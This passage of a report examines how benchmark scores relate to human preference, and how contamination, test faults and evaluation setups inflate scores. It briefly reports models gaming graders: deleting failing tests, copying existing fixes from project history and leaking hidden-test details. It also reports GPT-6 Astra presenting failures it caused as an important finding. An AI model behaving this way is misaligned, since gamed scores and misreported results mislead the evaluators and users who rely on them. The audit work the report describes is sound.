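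GPT-4o led on more of the tests than any other system, but participants preferred a simple combination of two older programs, in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the request and a small Llama 3 model answered the transcript. On every kind of test, at least one of the systems that process sound directly had beaten this combination. Many of the tests concerned accents, emotion, sarcasm and other things missing from a transcript, but most people asked questions that could be answered from the words alone, such as what a galaxy is. In a sample of 100 explanations for votes, 31% mentioned the level of detail, 24% helpfulness and 11% accuracy.

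In the benchmark with the strongest positive link to votes, models had to guess the speaker's age. All the models did worse than random guessing, so the link is unlikely to reflect a useful skill. With six systems and 20 benchmarks, a few such links should arise by chance.

The set-up may have been unfair to GPT-4o, because OpenAI designed it to reply in speech and participants only read its answers. Better benchmarks may also have narrowed the gap between scores and preferences. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between scores on a newer, broader speech benchmark and users' overall satisfaction. The study covers only seven models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 result will always hold for speech models.

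### When only the best models are compared

A correlation calculated over all models can be misleading about the few a buyer is considering. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. The table gives an invented example with eight models, where preference is the share of comparisons each model wins.

| Model | Benchmark score | Preference (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 20 |
| B | 45 | 35 |
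| C | 60 | 45 |
| D | 75 | 55 |
| E | 84 | 67 |
| F | 86 | 63 |
| G | 88 | 69 |
| H | 90 | 65 |

The correlation between benchmark score and human preference is 0.99 across all eight models but exactly zero across the top four. H has the highest score and comes third in preference. The benchmark works very well for ruling out A and B, but it doesn't help in choosing among E, F, G and H.

The size of the effect can be estimated. Suppose preference rises in a straight line with the score, with the same amount of scatter throughout. If the correlation over all models is *r*, and the scores of the selected models are only *u* times as spread out as those of the whole group, the correlation among the selected models is

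*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If benchmark scores and human preferences have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, the correlation falls to 0.38 among a selected group whose scores have a fifth of the original spread. The benchmark then puts about 62% of pairs of models in the order people prefer, compared with 86% across all models. The drop occurs because the selected models differ less in what the benchmark measures, not because the benchmark is worse.

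The Estonian results contain a real example. The exam scores and preference ratings that Lillepalu and Alumäe published give a correlation of about 0.84 across all 12 models, slightly below the figure they reported. The correlation drops to 0.54 without the three small open models and to 0.24 among the five models with the best exam scores. The formula predicts 0.47 for those five, and chance could easily explain the rest of the drop. GPT-4o, one of the five, scored 90% on the exams, but people liked its answers less than those of Google's much smaller Gemma 2 27B, which scored 76%.

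*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a much larger comparison, using data from more than 4,000 open models. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the rank correlation between average benchmark scores and preference was between 0.05 and 0.37, depending on how preference was measured. Among those with at least 70 billion, it was between 0.04 and 0.20, and the average score put only 48% to 57% of pairs in the right order. However, the preferences came from reward models rather than people, so the low figures may partly reflect the reward models' errors.

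Gutierrez and colleagues also found that averaging loses information. They used smaller models to learn how much to weight each benchmark question, then ranked the largest models with the weighted questions. The correlations rose to between 0.33 and 0.71. Some questions evidently did distinguish the models that the reward models favoured, but the other questions obscured this in a plain average.

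Another problem is that hardly any difference is left to measure when models score near a benchmark's maximum. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which uses results from November 2026, describes close comparisons in which both models answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and their scores differed by a single answer. A ranking based on such a gap could change if the test were run again. Harder benchmarks can spread the scores out again, but they will not predict preferences any better if they measure something users do not notice.

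### Differences between groups of people

Disagreement between groups of people limits how well any benchmark can predict preferences. In the survey by Petrova and colleagues, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so the groups agreed much more than they disagreed. Some of the difference between their rankings is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically. Still, a shift of two or three places is enough to change which model comes first, so a developer that relies on feedback from young enthusiasts could choose a different model from a developer that asks pensioners. Older participants also found the choice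 harder, declaring an overall tie in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for those under 35.

The same people also ranked models differently depending on what they were judging. xAI's Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it handled a conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. The two were still close in overall preference. Grok 3 would probably score higher on a reasoning benchmark, but many users would be just as happy with Magistral.

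The kind of conversation also matters. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information and only 2.4% as technical help, so programming skill could have little influence on the votes. It also judged that 92.6% had achieved their purpose. If both models usually do what the user asked, tone and presentation may well decide the vote. Participants with harder problems might have produced a ranking closer to the benchmarks.

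### What usage data add

Usage should partly reflect people's preferences, and usage records cover far more activity than any survey. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, publishes the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each model processes. In the 30 days to late October 2026, GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, processed 50.7 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 processed 23.2 trillion.

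Benchmarks rank the two models in the opposite order. The Intelligence Index, a widely used overall score, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated analysis that took the scores from OpenRouter, lists 58.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 27.8 for GLM 5.3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score in that analysis, 56.9, but was not among OpenRouter's ten most-used models.

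Developers don't necessarily like GLM 5.3 Flash better. A company sorting millions of support messages may choose a cheap, fast model that is good enough, even if its staff prefer a more expensive model's answers. Free versions of two models were among the ten most used in the last week of the data, and the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra processed more text over the month than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Speed matters too. Chi and colleagues found that the longer programmers had to wait, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. Developers may also stay with a model to avoid retesting their software.

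Token counts are an awkward measure because a model that gives longer answers processes more tokens for the same work. OpenRouter warns that its totals show how much developers use a model, not which model is best for a task.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once, and that some new releases mainly drew use from rival models while others mainly brought in new use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same service, reports that developers send routine work to cheap models and pay more for important or complicated tasks. It interprets the heavy use of some expensive models as a sign that quality often outweighs cost. This is some evidence that developers value ability, but it does not show that they use benchmarks to find it.

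A list of popular models can also hide a real connection between scores and preference. Weak, expensive models attract too few users to make the list, so the models on it tend to be either good or cheap. Among these, models with higher scores also tend to have higher prices, which can offset the effect of the scores on usage. Usage would be better evidence of preference if developers were choosing between models of similar price and speed, with neither set as the default.

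## Audits for benchmark overfitting

A benchmark score can overstate the ability it is meant to measure, and the correlations above don't correct for this. A model with an inflated score may disappoint people even on tasks just like those in the benchmark. Auditors try to find out which scores are inflated, by how much, and how it happened.

### Four routes to an inflated score

The best-known route to benchmark overfitting is contamination, where test items appear in the training data. Developers usually search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test and delete any matches. However, *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a paraphrased question can get past this search, and *Soft contamination* describes training items that match a test question in content but not in wording. Some developers therefore add looser checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal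 Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders can seldom repeat such a check, because few companies publish their training data. Zhang et al., in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, found that developers had reported this overlap for only 9 of 30 models.

Auditors who don't have the training data can look for test items in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four open base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test and their answers, none of which had been in its input. It also reproduced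 a typo from the original, "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and the reference answer. By that standard, 96% of the programming test HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K had leaked into ERNIE, compared with 9% and 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

They then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

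| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because a model that has memorised a school arithmetic problem may also be able to solve it. ERNIE's adjusted GSM8K score of 17% is surely too low. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but ERNIE's true rank among the four is unclear. The method also misses any item that a model has seen but cannot recite.

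A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test without using the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one such method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favours the closest ones in training. This breaks no rule, and the model may learn something useful, but it is overfitting if the gain disappears when the task changes slightly.

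Auditors can test for benchmark overfitting by altering familiar tasks. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

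The same researchers found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had also been exposed to the contents of hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When they prompted the model to list its instructions, the list included the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the task never mentions. Textbooks give vocal ranges, so the model could have guessed them. But when it was solving tasks normally, its output included hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, according to an automatic judge, compared with only one for its predecessor.

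Developers can also raise a model's score by choosing a favourable test setup. A model that writes code relies on other software to open files, run code and see error messages. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that a custom version of this software raised Claude 3.7's score on that benchmark from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, but Brand and Denain got 33% with their own tools. Some setups also generate several solutions and submit the best. Auditors can detect the effect by running every model in the same setup, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, although a shared setup still favours models trained with similar tools.

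A model can also exploit the grader during the run. For example, it might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. *ImpossibleBench* measures this behavior. To detect such exploits, auditors read the log of what the model did, or remove the shortcut and run the test again. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain did both for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark built from bugs that people have already fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successes. Its score dropped sharply when Jain hid the projects' history and restricted internet access. Jain writes for Cursor, which sells coding tools and has a commercial interest in such comparisons.

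### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of AI programming for much of 2024 and 2025. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grading program then runs two sets of unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

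OpenAI built the benchmark from a larger one, SWE-bench, whose tests often rejected correct solutions. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI kept 500. Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the 500 tasks within an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. In 2025 they estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were still faulty.

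OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) put the share of faulty tasks considerably higher. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool recognise a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests relied on a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that had not been requested. One of those descriptions covered a single bug, but the tests covered all three that the original fix had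 dealt with. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, though people sometimes quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may include a few more.

Tests that reject correct solutions lower models' scores, but they also favor models that have memorized the original fix, because those models can reproduce the names that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

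OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For each task, it had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. One language model graded how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models produced details of some tasks that could hardly have been guesses. Given part of one sentence from a task description, GPT-5.2 named the file, the method and the exact condition that the original programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task description and its fix, including the line numbers.

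OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same. There was also almost no room left for real improvement. If no model could fairly solve any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. OpenAI published examples of memorised tasks but didn't say how many there were, so outsiders can't tell how much of a given score came from memorisation.

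### Newer tests and private tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from longer tasks in several programming languages. In OpenAI's checks, contamination was rarer there and no model could recite a complete fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The recommendation lasted five months, until OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and engineers had found 249 in a separate review.

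These figures imply that models passed tasks they should not have been able to pass. Even on the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, known the original fix or looked it up. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Scale AI has since revised the public tasks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on 51 of the hardest, which Scale AI selected after removing ambiguous ones.

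DeepSWE uses original tasks instead of old bug reports, which avoids the problem of published solutions, at least for a time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the leading companies' models scored within 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro but spread out over 70 points on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, down from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat took this as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated the scores of some mid-range models.

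That may be right, but a harder test would produce the same pattern with no overfitting at all. Suppose the chance that a model solves a task depends on the gap between its ability, *a*, and the task's difficulty, *d*:

P(solves) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

Two models that score 90% and 80% on one test would score 55% and 35% on a test whose tasks are all 2 units harder. Their scores fall steeply and the gap between them doubles, even though neither model has memorised anything. A model that scored 39% on the easier test would drop to 8%, and a slightly larger increase in difficulty would take it close to zero.

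In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made some competition mathematics problems harder, and the average score of 16 models fell from 84.9% to 58.6%. This drop is not evidence of overfitting, because harder problems can lower scores without it. To show that a score was inflated, an auditor needs a new test that is no harder than the old one.

Keeping tasks private protects a benchmark for longer, since developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how hard the tasks are. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5% on Expert-SWE, a private OpenAI benchmark. The newer model leads by less than 5 points on Expert-SWE, compared with 14 on DeepSWE. Expert-SWE might be easier, or closer to what both models were trained on, but OpenAI has not said enough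 about its contents for anyone to tell.

### Fresh copies of old tests

The cleanest check is to write new questions that match an old benchmark in style and difficulty, then compare the two scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a test of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched these to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

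They also took unusual care to show that the two tests were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K, which therefore could not have been trained on it, did about equally well on both tests.

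Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drops were consistent across most of the Phi and Mistral families and tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as one would expect if they had memorised part of it. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The researchers thought this was mainly because a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

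GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, because school arithmetic is easy for current models. Cheng and colleagues have automated the method and applied it to harder problems. A language model turns each problem into a template and writes one program that picks new numbers and another that calculates the answer. In a simple case, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a problem in which a person with any name has *n* apples and gives away *k*, and the answer is *n* − *k*. Experts solved 220 of the resulting competition problems and accepted every one.

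The average score of 16 models fell from 84.5% to 70.3% on new versions of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. All 16 did worse, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small drops that leading models showed on GSM1k therefore do not mean that the best models are immune to overfitting, since those problems may have been too easy for memorization to matter.

Two comparisons support this reading. The average score hardly changed on GSM8K, which is easy and has circulated for years, or on Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as the AIME's but much less widely known. The large drop appeared only where problems were both difficult and familiar. The drop on the 2025 AIME, which had been public for less time, was about half as large.

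Some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic, because the AIME's setters keep the arithmetic easy and a program that draws new numbers may not. Beyond-AIME only partly controls for this if its setters cared less about easy arithmetic. The 2024 AIME has just 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about four of them. Familiarity probably explains much of the 14-point drop, but the drop is not a precise measure of familiarity's effect.

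### Fragile scores and steadier rankings

A buyer may not mind if every model's score is ten points too high, as long as their ranking is right. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made this distinction between scores and rankings central to the study of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied how they drove progress despite their faults. One reason they did is that rankings can remain accurate even when scores are wrong. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and found the ranking of models largely unchanged.

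Language models are a harder case because their training data differs more. In ImageNet's heyday, most competitors trained on the same photographs, but a company that builds a language model chooses its own data, which may include many multiple-choice questions or worked arithmetic problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as misconduct, but they show that it can badly distort comparisons between models.

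They took 56 base models and fitted the formula

accuracy = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the level below which a model only guesses, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions and tested them all again. The advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

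The newer models' advantage seems to have come mostly from extra training on tasks like those in the test. When the researchers gave this training to only some of the older models, a gap much like the original one appeared between them and the rest. Memorised answers were probably not the main cause, because on two other benchmarks the newer models had an advantage only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. A model that had only memorised MMLU would not have benefited from that change.

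Benchmarks also rank models more similarly when all the models have had the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on material from the benchmark being used. The average Kendall's *τ* between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, on average, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

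Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in models built for mathematical reasoning. Several research groups had trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with their own methods and reported gains averaging 27 points. Most of that lead disappeared when Wang and Heckel gave the base model and its descendants brief practice on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers. Models trained on answers from DeepSeek's stronger R1 model kept an advantage, so the practice did not erase every real difference. Wang and Heckel also found that the method of Hardt's group has a weakness, because its results depend on the choice of training material. Their scores on one mathematics test varied by more than 16% with that choice.

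Equal preparation has practical limits. The ranking study covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and an auditor cannot retrain a model that a company keeps on its own servers without the company's help. The adjusted ranking also shows which model would be best after further training, whereas chatbot users get the model as released. If a developer's extra practice has made that model better at a user's own task, the user benefits from it.

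Rankings can also be unstable. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and all of the top 30 coding agents changed places. The leader dropped to fifth and the third-placed agent to eighth. The five best agents lost nearly 15 points on average, well above the small change that is often enough to reorder the closely matched agents at the top of a leaderboard. ERNIE's fall from first to last among four base models is a more extreme case. Rankings tend to hold unless one model gains much more than the others from a fault in the test.

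### What companies disclose

Buyers can correct for these problems only if they know how a company obtained its scores. Ganhotra examined the tables in several launch announcements from 2026 and found that the companies often left this out. In April, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5's score on Expert-SWE beside its scores on public benchmarks, but gave no results on it for rival models and did not say what the tasks were or who had checked them. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 included an internal coding test that compared the model only with its predecessor. Cursor led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with its own benchmark.

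The companies disclosed some doubts. In a footnote to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI said that labs had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic said that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. These disclosures give readers reason to be wary of the scores, but not enough information to estimate how many points to subtract.

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did to prevent leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If some tasks are cleaner than others, it would include a separate score for the cleaner ones. Ganhotra would hold companies' private benchmarks to the same standard, and criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its two audits without identifying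 the tasks that failed.

The separate score would probably help buyers most, because it measures the damage. The proposal does less to address favourable setups. The differences of 8 and 25 points that Brand and Denain describe came from the software around the model, so an audit trail should also record that software and the number of attempts the model had at each task. The audit trail would still depend on companies reporting their private tests truthfully, unless they let an outsider run them.

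### What an inflated score says about preference

Overfitting makes a score weaker evidence of ability, and the earlier formula for expected quality shows by how much. In the example for that formula, a model that scored 90 had an expected quality of 86. If some developers overfit more than others, and this raises the standard deviation of the error from 5 to 10, the model's expected quality falls to 80, even after subtracting the average inflation from every score. Choosing the top scorer is then much riskier.

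Evidence of overfitting doesn't show that people dislike a model, which can still be quite capable. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, yet it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size. Someone who chose it for arithmetic on a cheap computer might have been very pleased with it. Users may also care little about the ability whose score is inflated. For example, raters liked the models that imitated ChatGPT even though some of those models' benchmark scores fell.

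A benchmark score free of overfitting also doesn't establish that people will like a model's work. It can show that the model writes code that passes the tests, but a project's maintainers may still reject that code. Audits can explain part of the gap between scores and experience, particularly when a model does worse on a company's own code than on famous open-source projects, but they cannot measure that gap because none of those described here included people's opinions of the results.

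## Expert review and user trials

After a model's code has passed its tests, someone still has to decide whether to use the code. Researchers have studied this decision by asking the people who normally make it, such as software maintainers and employers, to review models' work. Others have run trials in which people use a model to complete a task. These trials can reveal further problems, because a person may leave out important facts, misread the answer or ignore good advice.

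### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic grading with software maintainers' decisions. In open-source projects, a contributor proposes a change, called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. SWE-bench Verified replaces that decision with unit tests.

The study recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one works on Sphinx, a documentation tool; and one works on pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of them, 265 patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

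The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, without knowing who or what had written them. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They ignored the usual rule that contributors must supply tests with their code, which helped the models. But they also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change.

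Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this, the researchers mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers then used this figure as a baseline:

adjusted approval = share of the model's patches that maintainers accept / 0.68.

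A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, maintainers' approval averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the noise in their decisions.

The published figures allow a rough check. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts, or 56%, passed the tests. Given the gap of 34.9 points, maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 37% of those that passed. Dividing 37% by 0.68 gives about 55%, so about 45% of the passing patches fell short.

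The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error, the true figure could be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the share of passing patches that fell short between about 30% and 53%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already public. If so, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. Neither problem is large enough to remove the gap.

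This design isolates the effect of the grader. The maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests were run on, so differences in the model, the task or the instructions cannot explain why their judgments differed from the test results.

The result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found that many of the same benchmark's tests were too strict, because a test can be too strict in one way and too lax in another. For example, a test that requires a particular function name may still accept clumsy code that uses it. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as about 19%, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding of serious faults in at least 16.4% of the benchmark.

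### Why maintainers rejected passing code

Some of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches broke another part of the program, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem. The automatic grader therefore missed some clear errors as well as poor style.

The gap does not seem to come from maintainers being fussy about small details. They rated the human patches, on average, about 90% of the way to mergeable, and put about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. When the researchers counted every patch that reached 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half what they did on the benchmark.

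The reasons for rejection also show differences between models that can't be seen in the benchmark score. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality than code from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 was accepted hardly more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

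There is only weak evidence that the gap has been growing. The models' benchmark scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their adjusted approval, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap appeared to widen for Sphinx and pytest but not for scikit-learn.

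The models had one attempt at each task and no chance to revise. A human contributor who submits an overlong patch usually gets a comment and can shorten it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, the tasks were small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, and larger changes leave more room for poor design.

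*FrontierCode 2.0*, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% the following month, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This suggests that even the best models still often produce code that a maintainer would reject. The tasks differ from those in the maintainer study, so the score cannot be used to measure how much models have improved since then.

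### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, having models attempt them, and repeating the test as models improve. The researcher Anson Ho tried this with tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

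Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

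Epoch graded the models' work against a rubric of what it expects from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. They regard this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision.

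A model can earn a fairly high rubric score and still produce very little usable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others. A model that meets 65% of requirements will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82% the figure is 14%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others, but a model can still improve for a long time without saving an employer much work, then become useful rather suddenly.

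Some of the faults would be hard for an automatic test to catch. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one.

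In November, Epoch tested six recent models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as a single score that combines many benchmarks.

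The October results had shown the opposite mismatch. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on Epoch's tasks, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the index, 169 to 166. Bogaart and colleagues later estimated a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was the more capable model.

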